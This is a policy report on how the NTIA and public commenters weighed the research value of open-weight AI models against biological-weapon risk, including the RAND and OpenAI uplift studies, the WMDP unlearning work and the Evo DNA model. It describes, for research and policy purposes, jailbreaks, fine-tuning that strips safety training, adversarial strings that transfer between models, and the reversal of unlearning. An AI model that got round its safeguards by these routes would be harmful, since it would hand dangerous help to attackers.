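# How government reviews weighed the research benefits of open-weight AI models against biological misuse

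## What governments were asked to decide about open weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to an input. Meta, Google and Mistral AI, among others, have published the weights of some of their models. Other developers offer closed models, whose weights they keep private. People can use a closed model only through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs.

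Once a model's weights are public, researchers outside the company can examine its inner workings, test it and build protections for it. Malicious users can also remove its original protections, and the developer can neither detect nor stop this. Officials worried in particular that such a model might help someone make a biological weapon. By early 2024, EU negotiators had agreed to exempt open models from part of the AI Act, the UK's AI Safety Institute had made widely available weights a stated priority, and the US president had ordered a report on open-weight models (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*).

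### What publishing the weights lets people do

Someone who has a model's weights can read its activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. They can also compute its gradients, which show how the output would shift if each weight changed slightly. An ordinary API returns little more than the output.

They can also change the model. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means further training on new data. Other methods need no new data. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, pruning removes some of the parameters, and merging combines several models into one. All of this takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch, according to *AI Model Weights*, a chapter of the 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's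 Llama 2 series cost around $6 million (3.3 million hours of processor time at $1.80 an hour), which people who fine-tune those models don't have to spend.

The saving is the same whether the purpose is good or bad. When Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, it included filters against sexual imagery. Users got round them easily, and pornography from modified versions soon spread online, including images of real people who had not consented.

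Finally, people can run the model on their own machines. A hospital or a bank can then use it without sending confidential records to the developer. For the same reason, the developer cannot see what anyone does with it. The developer also cannot take the model back, because copies remain on other people's disks even if a hosting site such as Hugging Face deletes its own. Meta released its first LLaMA model in 2023 to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights soon leaked. Mistral AI distributed Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls.

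Both points need qualification. Commercial services that host open-weight models know which models their customers run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. Large models are also more likely to need a commercial data centre, where a legal takedown request has some chance of working. Closed models, meanwhile, are not automatically secure. Users "jailbreak" them with prompts that get past the safeguards, and some developers sell a fine-tuning service that can also erode safeguards. But the developer of a closed model can screen what users send, mix safety examples into their fine-tuning data, or block an account. The NTIA judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards of this kind.

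A developer has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Under structured access, it might give the weights only to vetted researchers. In a staged release, it spreads publication over time. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2, releasing the four sizes between February and November 2019. Much of the argument about research is over whether these options would meet researchers' needs.

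### The order behind the US review

In October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the safe development and use of AI. Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and the NTIA did the work. The consultation had to cover the risk that people fine-tune such models or remove their safeguards. It also had to cover the benefits to innovation and research, "including research into AI safety and risk management", and ways to manage the risks and benefits.

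The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict parts of the data without human labels. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (here, the same thing as weights) and apply across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

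The order gave three examples of such tasks. The first was making it much easier for people without expertise to develop, obtain or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The others were carrying out powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Together with the wording about easy modification, this meant that the order judged a model by what it could do after someone had removed its safeguards, which is the right test for weights that anyone can alter.

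Other parts of the order give biology more attention. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Section 4.4, on CBRN threats, has "a particular focus on biological weapons". It directed the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how AI could help produce or counter such weapons, and the Department of Defense to commission a National Academies study of how AI can increase biosecurity risks and how AI applied to biology can reduce them. The president therefore asked other bodies about AI as a defence against biological threats. Section 4.6 allowed the NTIA to consider this use, since the word "including" keeps the list of research benefits open, but did not specifically direct it to.

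The NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February and gave the public until 27 March to reply. It asked which components of a model must be available, and to whom, before anyone can analyse, evaluate or red-team it (attack it to find its flaws). This question was central to the claim that open weights benefit research. The agency received 332 comments. In July it published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A later order rescinded the executive order that had prompted the request on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

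### Four claims about research

Supporters of open weights tend to say simply that publication helps research. This combines at least four claims, each about a kind of research that needs something different from the developer.

General AI safety research includes interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts. In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced the components that GPT-2 small uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence, such as the person who is given something. Work like this needs the model's weights and activations, which an ordinary API does not provide. Kapoor and colleagues call weights "essential" for several forms of interpretability, security and safety research. They add that closed developers regularly retire old models, after which outsiders cannot reproduce results obtained with them. But the weights do not have to be public for interpretability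 research, because a developer can use its own staff or lend a copy to outsiders.

An independent auditor with only an API account can repeat some of a developer's tests, such as measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests, provided the developer tolerates the questions. The auditor needs the weights or a very permissive fine-tuning service to learn how the model behaves after fine-tuning. The NTIA went further and described access to weights as necessary for most useful testing, though not sufficient for exhaustive testing. "Necessary" seems too strong for tests that only examine a model's answers to questions. The second claim is easier to defend, because an auditor who suspects that a benchmark's questions were in the training data has to look at that data, which publishing the weights does not provide.

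Research on safeguards against misuse covers how to stop a model from giving dangerous help and how well those measures hold up under attack. Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, an experiment that requires nearly unrestricted control of the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) examines a different safeguard, filtering the training data so that the protection resists later tampering. Filtering happens before the weights exist, so researchers need the data and computing power to train a model. Publishing the resulting model then lets others try to break its protection.

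This kind of work can help attackers too. Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made models produce objectionable content, and strings they developed on open models also worked on closed ones such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of closed models can learn about this weakness from the research, but attackers can use the same method to exploit it.

Defensive biology means using AI to detect or counter biological threats. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Such a company might adapt a biological design tool, a model trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, to flag an order that resembles a pathogen but matches no known one. It might want to run the model privately because its customers' orders are confidential. It could do that with a downloaded model, but a licensed copy under structured access would also work. The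 executive order called for standards and stress tests for DNA screening but didn't specify what access to models, if any, the work requires.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. An appendix to the paper by Kapoor and colleagues gives eleven examples of research that used open models, including work on interpretability, attacks on safety training, watermarking, medical applications and brain imaging. None is about biosecurity. The list is not meant to be complete, but it shows where the documented benefits lay when the NTIA began its review.

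### Marginal risk and the NTIA's three conditions

To weigh any of this, a government needs a baseline. If a model will explain how a pathogen spreads and so will an encyclopaedia, the model has added little danger. Kapoor and colleagues built their paper around this point. They define marginal risk as the extra risk to society from open models, compared with closed models or with technology that already exists, such as web search. Their method comes from threat modelling in computer security and has six steps:

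1. Name the threat, and who would carry it out with what resources.
2. Describe how much of the harm already occurs without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete, including the one on biosecurity. They stressed that an incomplete analysis was not necessarily wrong, but could not by itself demonstrate a marginal risk. Their method does not always clear open models, even though several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host them, including Meta and Hugging Face. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images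 of real people, where open models have already done clear harm and good defences are hard to find.

A more serious limitation, which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks. It leaves out what society loses when a developer does not release a model, and it cannot address dangers that nobody has yet thought of.

The NTIA adopted the idea and extended it to benefits. It would count a risk or a benefit as marginal only under three conditions:

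1. **A difference from closed models.** The effect differs in size between dual-use foundation models with public weights and those without.
2. **A difference from other technology and smaller models.** The effect is greater than what comes from non-AI technology, such as search engines, or from AI models outside the order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. **A difference from weights already released.** The effect comes from future releases, over and above what existing open-weight models already bring, since nobody can withdraw those.

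The agency added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. It also admitted that it is difficult to tell from current evidence which effects meet all three conditions. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so their results provide a baseline but little information about the next release. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting a dangerous model might therefore arrive only after its release.

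### A safeguard experiment under the three conditions

Suppose a university group downloads an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters and trains it to refuse questions about growing dangerous pathogens. The group then fine-tunes it on harmful examples and records how much fine-tuning it takes to remove the refusals, which is useful research on misuse.

A 7-billion-parameter model is too small to be a dual-use foundation model under the order, so its benefits are not counted. The order's definition starts at "tens of billions" of parameters, which the NTIA read as a threshold of 10 billion. The experiment also slightly weakens the case for publishing bigger models. If the group can learn the lesson on a small model, the added benefit of releasing a 70-billion-parameter model is limited to what the group could not learn from the small one, such as whether the same safeguard survives at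 the larger scale.

Suppose the group repeats the experiment on a 70-billion-parameter model. The benefit now counts as a marginal benefit of open weights only if closed access could not have supported the work. A commercial fine-tuning service, such as the one OpenAI offered for GPT-3.5 in January 2024, probably could not have supported it, because the developer chooses the method and can screen the data, and a careful developer would remove harmful examples. Structured access probably would have been enough, since the developer could lend the group its weights under contract without publishing them. Publishing the weights would still allow work by people whom no developer would vet, let researchers repeat the experiment after the developer retires the model, and lead to many more attempts to break the safeguard. The value of these additional benefits depends on how freely developers lend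 their weights.

The research benefit of releasing new weights also has to be compared with what researchers can do with weights already released. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, for example, was public before the NTIA began its review. An experiment that can be done on Llama 2 doesn't justify publishing its successor, unless the successor behaves differently in a way that matters to the safeguard being tested.

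The same conditions also apply to harm, so advice on pathogens is not a marginal risk if a 7-billion-parameter model can give it or a search engine can find it. But the NTIA did not hold strictly to its size threshold. It acknowledged as a limitation that many highly capable open-weight models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and that newer small models can match older large ones. Its discussion of societal risks and benefits drew on models below the threshold. Although biological design tools were only beginning to pass 10 billion parameters, the agency wanted the discussion to include sufficiently capable ones "of any scale" because they could potentially be used to make weapons. Its passage on safety research makes no similar exception for experiments on small models.

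## The evidence on biological misuse available in early 2024

When the NTIA opened its inquiry, two experiments had compared people who planned a biological attack with a language model's help to people who had only the internet. Both used models from 2023, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Two other pieces of evidence, a test of models' hazardous knowledge and a DNA model called Evo, appeared within weeks of the inquiry's opening. Trials and assessments in 2025 and 2026 covered much stronger models, so the early studies show what reviewers knew in 2024 rather than what AI can do now.

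### Attack plans written with and without a language model

The research organisation RAND ran the first experiment in 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 45 researchers, in teams of three, played malicious groups and wrote plans for an attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

The main comparison covers 12 of the 15 teams, three in each of four scenarios. One scenario involved a doomsday cult that wants a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a large language model (LLM) labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Four teams therefore worked without a model and eight worked with one.

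Eight judges, four from biology and four from security, scored the plans for feasibility in their own field, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met to discuss their disagreements before giving final scores. Mouton and colleagues then combined the biological score $B$ and the operational score $O$ into a viability score, $\sqrt{B \times O}$. This formula penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scores 5 in one field and 1 in the other gets about 2.2, while a plan that scores 3 in both gets 3.

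Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams using LLM A did slightly better than the internet-only teams and teams using LLM B did somewhat worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7.

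The chat logs suggest some reasons. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to ordinary web searches. LLM B was more forthcoming, but its users had to check its answers. The experiment therefore partly measured how well the models' safeguards worked, which limits its relevance to open weights. Mouton and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models or models without safeguards, which a malicious user of open weights would probably want. They also withheld the models' names, so readers cannot tell whether either was open-weight.

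The three remaining teams all had a model and worked on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among the 15. The third team, made up of language-model experts with no background in biology or operations, scored 5.24, the highest of all. Four judges instead of eight scored its plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers attributed the team's success mainly to careful reading of published papers, not to the model. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model.

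### GPT-4 on five separate tasks

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an experiment with 100 participants who worked individually. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well.

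Each participant had a supervised session of up to five hours to answer five questions, one for each stage from the idea for a biological threat to its release. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The researchers also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

Experts using GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness. Students using it scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI suggested that the completeness gains might partly reflect the length of GPT-4's answers, since people using the internet don't write down every relevant detail they find. GPT-4 did not save participants time, and innovation scores were low with or without it.

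The researchers gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Of all the groups in the two experiments, these experts came closest to testing a model with its safeguards removed. But this makes them hard to compare with the students, because the experts' larger gain could come from their skill, from the missing refusals or from chance. GPT-4 was also a closed model, and open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones at the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what might happen if a model as capable as GPT-4 were released with open weights than about the open-weight models people could already download.

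### Why a small study can miss a real effect

A non-significant result means that chance could plausibly explain the difference, though the difference may still be real. A study's statistical power, its ability to detect a real effect, depends on the size of the effect, how much results vary and the number of independent observations. In the RAND experiment, each plan counts as one observation, so the main comparison rests on 12 observations, even though dozens of people took part.

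Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about one point on the nine-point scale. They would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22. Dividing the published difference of −0.22 by its t-value of −0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.45. With 12 teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better.

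The experiment is therefore evidence against a very large improvement from those particular models with their safeguards on, but it is compatible with a model raising a typical plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3. The report's main finding, that planning a biological attack lay beyond the models' "capability frontier", is stronger than these statistics support, although the researchers also relied on the chat logs. Their later statement that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk" is more accurate.

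OpenAI likewise acknowledged that its sample could reveal only very large effects. In March 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* cited the experts' higher accuracy scores as a sign that future models might help more. Those scores are a reasonable cause for concern but weak evidence of uplift. The same people answered all five questions, so higher scores on several of them do not independently confirm one another.

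Even a statistically significant result would not have shown how dangerous the effect was, since OpenAI said that researchers did not yet know what size of improvement would be meaningful. Also, if a model helped only one capable group in a hundred, the average score would barely move, even though that group might be the only one able to carry out an attack. OpenAI tried to address this by counting answers that scored at least 8 out of 10. More participants reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every question, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

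### Planning an attack and carrying it out

Both experiments tested what people could write down. To carry out a plan, an attacker also needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng's comparison with the Olympics, where planning how to win a medal is very different from winning one. They also note that only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over about 50 years used a biological weapon, and that the median death toll of those 36 was zero.

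Even a clear improvement in planning would not show that a model makes a successful attack more likely. Conversely, a model that adds nothing to a written plan might still help someone work out why an experiment failed. The researchers could not have observed that kind of help, because neither study put anyone in a laboratory.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security expected practical barriers to fall as laboratory work became more automated, including through machines that people can rent and control remotely. If that happens, missing information will account for more of what holds an attacker back. In early 2024 this was a forecast that the two experiments could not test.

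The same comment pointed out that no study had measured what a model could add after someone had deliberately trained it on relevant material, such as virology papers. In the nearest experiment, researchers at MIT spent about $200 on computing to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 so that it answered virology questions it would previously have refused. They did not compare its help with that of the internet alone, so the experiment does not measure marginal risk.

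### Measuring hazardous knowledge and trying to remove it

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge, so that the model cannot provide it even if someone gets past its refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of such knowledge and a method for removing it. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The March 2024 version of the test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,520 concern biology and the rest cybersecurity and chemistry.

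The questions are a proxy for the most dangerous knowledge, because publishing that knowledge would help attackers. They cover knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it, and experts removed questions they considered sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy.

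A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is harder to interpret because the model may have memorised facts without being able to combine them into a workable procedure. The benchmark can show whether a safeguard has reduced a model's knowledge, but not how much that knowledge would help anyone, because it involves no human users and no comparison with the internet.

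The unlearning method, called CUT in this version, fine-tunes the model to reduce a combined error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

To build the forget term, the researchers first compare the model's activations when a prompt describes it as a novice in a topic and when a prompt describes it as an expert. The difference gives a direction from expert to novice. They add a multiple of that direction to the original model's activations on hazardous text, and the forget term measures how far the updated model's activations are from this target. The retain term measures how far the updated model has drifted from the original on harmless text from Wikipedia, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. Training pushes the model towards a novice's activations on hazardous topics while limiting changes on other topics.

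Li and colleagues tested the method on two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B (7 billion parameters) and Yi-34B (34 billion). The general subjects below come from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would give 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
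| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

The altered model's scores on hazardous biology fell almost to chance, while it kept most of its general knowledge. But its scores also fell to about the level of guessing on ordinary virology, which people working on vaccines or outbreaks need to know. As a remedy, Li and colleagues proposed structured access, in which the public would get the altered model and approved users, such as virology researchers, would get the original.

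The protection held up against one automated search for prompts that would recover the removed knowledge, though the researchers tried it on only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. Fine-tuning reversed the protection in another open-weight model, Mistral-7B. After the researchers removed the model's cybersecurity knowledge, further training on cybersecurity text restored its performance. They did not report the same test for biology, but they stated that the method does not stop people from restoring hazardous knowledge in open models.

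This research on safeguards against misuse used open weights, although structured access could also have supported it. Its method protects closed models better than open ones, because the developer of a closed model can stop users from retraining it or apply unlearning again afterwards. Of the two models in the main tests, only Yi-34B was large enough to meet the NTIA's size threshold.

Publishing the weights and the benchmark also allowed other groups to continue the work. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP and Zephyr-7B to compare newer unlearning methods. This is a lasting benefit for safeguard research but not for defensive biology, since the benchmark does not detect pathogens or help develop treatments.

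### Why biological design tools raise a separate question

Language models mainly make existing information easier to find and use. The NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of its July 2024 report, contrasts this with biological design tools, which can create new information, for example by proposing a protein that no one has described before. OpenAI similarly distinguished wider access to known threats from the creation of new ones, and designed its experiment around access.

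Neither human experiment therefore measured the marginal risk of design tools. To do that, researchers would have to compare the tools with the design software that biologists already use, and eventually test in a laboratory whether the designs work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security knew of no published evaluation of how much tools like Evo would add to weapons design. The likely users also differ, since a language model might help a novice understand a published method, while a design tool mostly extends what a trained scientist can do. The two risks can still combine, because language models can help people operate design tools.

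Evo, released in February 2024, can generate DNA, RNA and protein sequences. As a safety measure, its developers left out of its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants). The developers also published the weights, and in less than a month others had fine-tuned Evo on data about the capsids, or protein shells, of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans.

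The purpose appears to have been medical. LatchBio's *Engineering AAVs with Evo and AlphaFold*, the company account that the Johns Hopkins comment cites, presents the work as drug development. Researchers modify these capsids to carry therapeutic genes into patients' cells, as the Wyss Institute's *Machine learning how to create better AAV gene delivery vehicles* explains. The case is not an example of misuse, and it does not show that a fine-tuned Evo could design a dangerous virus. Capsid data are only a small part of the data that Evo's developers had left out.

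The evidence shows that other people can start to fill a gap that a developer deliberately left in a model's training. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security knew of no technical obstacle to training Evo on the excluded viruses at a fraction of its original cost, if the data were available. That condition matters because governments might still be able to restrict access to the most dangerous biological data after a model's weights are public.

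## What the public comments to the NTIA said about research and biosecurity

The NTIA had little evidence on biological misuse to offer the public when it consulted them in February and March 2024. Its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, contained nine groups of questions. The agency asked how open models could support scientific research, and how publishing weights could improve AI's safety and security and "the robustness of public preparedness against potential AI risks". It also asked whether some forms of access might balance benefits and risks better than others, and whether particular people or organisations should or should not have the weights.

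None of the questions mentioned biological or other CBRN weapons. The closest, question 2d, was about new ways states or others might use the weights to create security risks, and it listed public health among the things at stake. The request also quoted the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but left out the three examples that follow it, including the one about non-experts and CBRN weapons.

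The NTIA told commenters that they did not have to answer every question, so leaving out biology is weak evidence that a commenter thought the risk was small.

### What 332 comments amount to

The NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362. These counts show how many people and organisations chose to write, but they don't measure the evidence. Anyone could submit a comment, and many of the best-known commenters had a stake in the outcome. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models, Meta publishes weights, OpenAI sells access to closed models, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security works on biological threats.

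The comments also overlap, so a tally of them would count some contributors twice. The Open Source Initiative and the advocacy group Public Knowledge each signed a joint letter drafted by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, then sent their own comments. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote one comment, signed another, and co-wrote the paper by Kapoor and colleagues that both cite.

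This section draws mostly on six of the 332 comments, read in full, from Hugging Face, Public Knowledge, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They cover a wide range of views but cannot represent the whole consultation. The Open Source Initiative also summarised 31 comments, and none of its summaries mentions biosecurity or weapons. However, the summaries are only a few sentences long, and the Initiative, which chose the comments, campaigns for open source.

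### The case for giving researchers the weights

Hugging Face made the most detailed argument, mostly about independent testing. Some tests cannot be run through an ordinary API. To measure a model's energy use, researchers have to run it on hardware they control. To find out whether a model has memorised private text, or whether its training data included a benchmark's questions, they may need its activations or the raw scores it uses to choose each word.

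Developing a new test is also much cheaper on one's own machine, because it takes many attempts on many versions of a system. The company's researchers developed tests for bias in image generators this way before applying them to commercial products.

It also argued that developers decide how to report their own results and can unintentionally make their products look better than they are. It added that developers can change the model behind an API at any time, or edit users' prompts before the model receives them, so outsiders may not know what they have tested.

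Hugging Face also gave an example from security research, in which researchers used Llama 2 to develop a way of "stealing" the last layer of a closed model through its API. Their work exposed the weakness before attackers could exploit it widely. Biosecurity appears once in the comment's 20 pages, where Hugging Face cited an article on protein design as a case in which openness and security can both benefit, but did not explain how. The company considered sexual images made without consent the most serious risk of new models.

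The company also said that open weights could be riskier than an API only if the attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning the API does not offer, software can easily recognise malicious outputs, and the API's safeguards withstand simple evasion. The reasoning is that keeping the weights private achieves little if the provider can neither spot nor stop misuse.

Hugging Face did not apply these conditions to biology, where they may be only partly met. An attacker might well need fine-tuning that a careful provider would refuse. But misuse is hard to recognise automatically, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. Requiring all the conditions also seems too strict, since a provider that catches only some misuse can still block those users. In its comment, OpenAI (2024) gave the example of state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whom it had found and disrupted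 with Microsoft. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) argued in *Comments of Public Knowledge* that open models let academics, journalists and civil society groups investigate AI systems independently, much as outside programmers find bugs in open-source software. They conceded that weights alone do not allow full scrutiny. They compared publishing only the weights to giving away a finished program without its source code, and thought access to the training data, or at least detailed information about it, was perhaps the most important part of openness. They gave no example from biosecurity.

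Garcia and colleagues also distinguished truly dual-purpose systems, whose useful function itself creates the danger, from general-purpose language models, which can do harm only because they can do so many things. A program that repairs software flaws, for example, is dual-purpose if it could also exploit them. They opposed rules that would burden general-purpose models because of possible misuse. They did not discuss biological design tools, but by their definition a tool that designs viral proteins for gene therapy looks closer to the dual-purpose kind, so their argument against burdening general-purpose models would not automatically apply to it.

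Several other commenters made research claims, according to the Open Source Initiative:

- **EleutherAI**, a nonprofit that trains and publishes open models, wanted people to be able to study a model's internal behaviour in use and look for warning signs in its training data. These are claims about general safety research and independent testing, and the second depends on the data as well as the weights.
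- **GitHub**, the code-hosting company, pointed to work on the interpretability, safety and security of models.
- **Meta** emphasised wider access to AI's benefits and the US national interest, and asked for common standards for assessing risk. The summary of its comment names no particular kind of research.

MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, argued that developers of safety benchmarks need open weights. Its safety group includes companies that publish weights and companies that don't, so it had less reason than most commenters to favour either side.

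The letter that Mozilla helped draft was mainly about how to weigh risks. Garcia and colleagues, who signed it, described it as a call to judge open models by their marginal risk. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which did not fully agree with the letter, noted that it also warned against broad export controls on general-purpose models and that it accepted that openness may worsen some AI risks. Neither description mentions a biosecurity benefit.

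Researchers at Stanford and Princeton likewise asked the government to base policy on marginal risk. Stanford HAI (2024), the comment from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reviewed the research on seven kinds of misuse, including biosecurity. The Open Source Initiative lists innovation, transparency, diversification and competitiveness as the benefits the comment named. Biology therefore came up as a danger to assess, with no claim that open weights help defend against biological misuse.

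Twenty-three people from different sectors signed the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Open Foundation AI* (2024) in a personal capacity. They thought that open models would let more people probe AI systems and identify risks. They also expected benefits for public health and biomedical research, and mentioned AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is a tool for biology rather than for defence against biological threats. The group listed CBRN misuse among the risks that experts had already identified and studied.

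The supporters of openness named general safety research, independent testing and, less often, research on safeguards. None of them gave a worked example of open weights helping anyone detect or counter a biological threat. They could have given one in answer to the question about public preparedness, but Hugging Face wrote about reproducibility, privacy and attacks on models, and Garcia and colleagues wrote about audits and accountability. Perhaps few examples existed in early 2024, or perhaps these commenters, who mostly work on software and technology policy, did not know of them.

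### The case for caution

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted that open models let independent experts test them and study their inner workings, but said that closed systems could also let such experts in for testing. It did not discuss what those experts would need to see, or whether closed systems could also support the study of a model's inner workings.

It was also the only one of the six to describe who might need a dangerous biological model for good purposes. It wrote that vaccine developers and cell biologists may need a range of advanced design tools, possibly including some with dual-use capabilities. It concluded that limits should include exceptions for such people, not that everyone should have the tools.

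The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cited BioMistral as one example of how outsiders can add capabilities that the original developer did not provide. Researchers had made BioMistral by training an open-weight model, Mistral 7B, on the openly available papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. They reported that it outperformed existing open-source medical models. BioMistral is also an example of useful medical research that began with someone else's published weights.

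Its policy proposal was narrow. It wanted the government to concentrate on models that could do one of two things:

1. make it substantially easier to bring back viruses with pandemic potential that are extinct or exist only in laboratories;
2. make it substantially easier to create new or enhanced biological agents that could start a pandemic.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggested export controls for sufficiently dangerous models. Despite the name, such controls can restrict technical information that people share inside the United States, and the Commerce Department could conceivably use them to stop a developer from posting weights for download. The government has rarely used them to block the publication of software, and each attempt was controversial. The Center called the earlier attempts a "cautionary tale" and asked the NTIA to consider whether equivalent models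 would be available from countries that the controls could not reach. It wanted the rules ready in case a sufficiently dangerous model appeared, but did not propose imposing controls in 2024.

OpenAI agreed that open weights had helped academics study the internals of models. It proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more test for catastrophic risks before any kind of release. For open-weight releases, it said the tests should include what a malicious user could do by modifying the model, for instance through fine-tuning.

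Two parts of the comment are less convincing. OpenAI wrote that its experiment with GPT-4 had found "no significant marginal risk", but the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect. OpenAI also argued that cheaper models should not need such tests, because on current evidence they were much less likely to pose catastrophic risks. That may have been true of language models, but a specialised design tool can be small and cheap, as with the DNA model Evo, which had 7 billion parameters. The Johns Hopkins comment, by contrast, applied its recommendations to broad biological design tools as well as the most advanced language models, on the grounds that the tools were likely to grow quickly.

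OpenAI also considered what to do if a model proved too dangerous and its safeguards could not survive publication. It proposed strengthening defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving public health systems' ability to detect new outbreaks. It noted that these measures might have nothing to do with AI. Companies could temporarily limit access to a new model while others prepared. On this view, society may need biological defences before a release, and the release itself contributes little to them.

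The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the loss of human control over advanced AI, called research by outsiders "an important consideration in favor of current models being made more open", because it helps people understand models and reduce their risks. MIRI believed that existing systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe. For future models, it proposed giving researchers limited access to the internals without a public release, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that supplies researchers with computing power and other tools.

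MIRI ranked CBRN threats, such as an engineered pandemic, and attacks on critical infrastructure as the most severe near-term risks. It suggested testing for misuse by having a skilled person try to get dangerous help from the model, using every feasible enhancement. If that person fails despite drawing out the model's full abilities, the weights may be safe to release. MIRI acknowledged that someone may later discover a technique the tester did not have.

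### What structured access could replace

The commenters' main disagreement about research was over whether outsiders need public weights or would do as well with controlled access. They meant different things by controlled access, so the answer is less clear than either side suggested.

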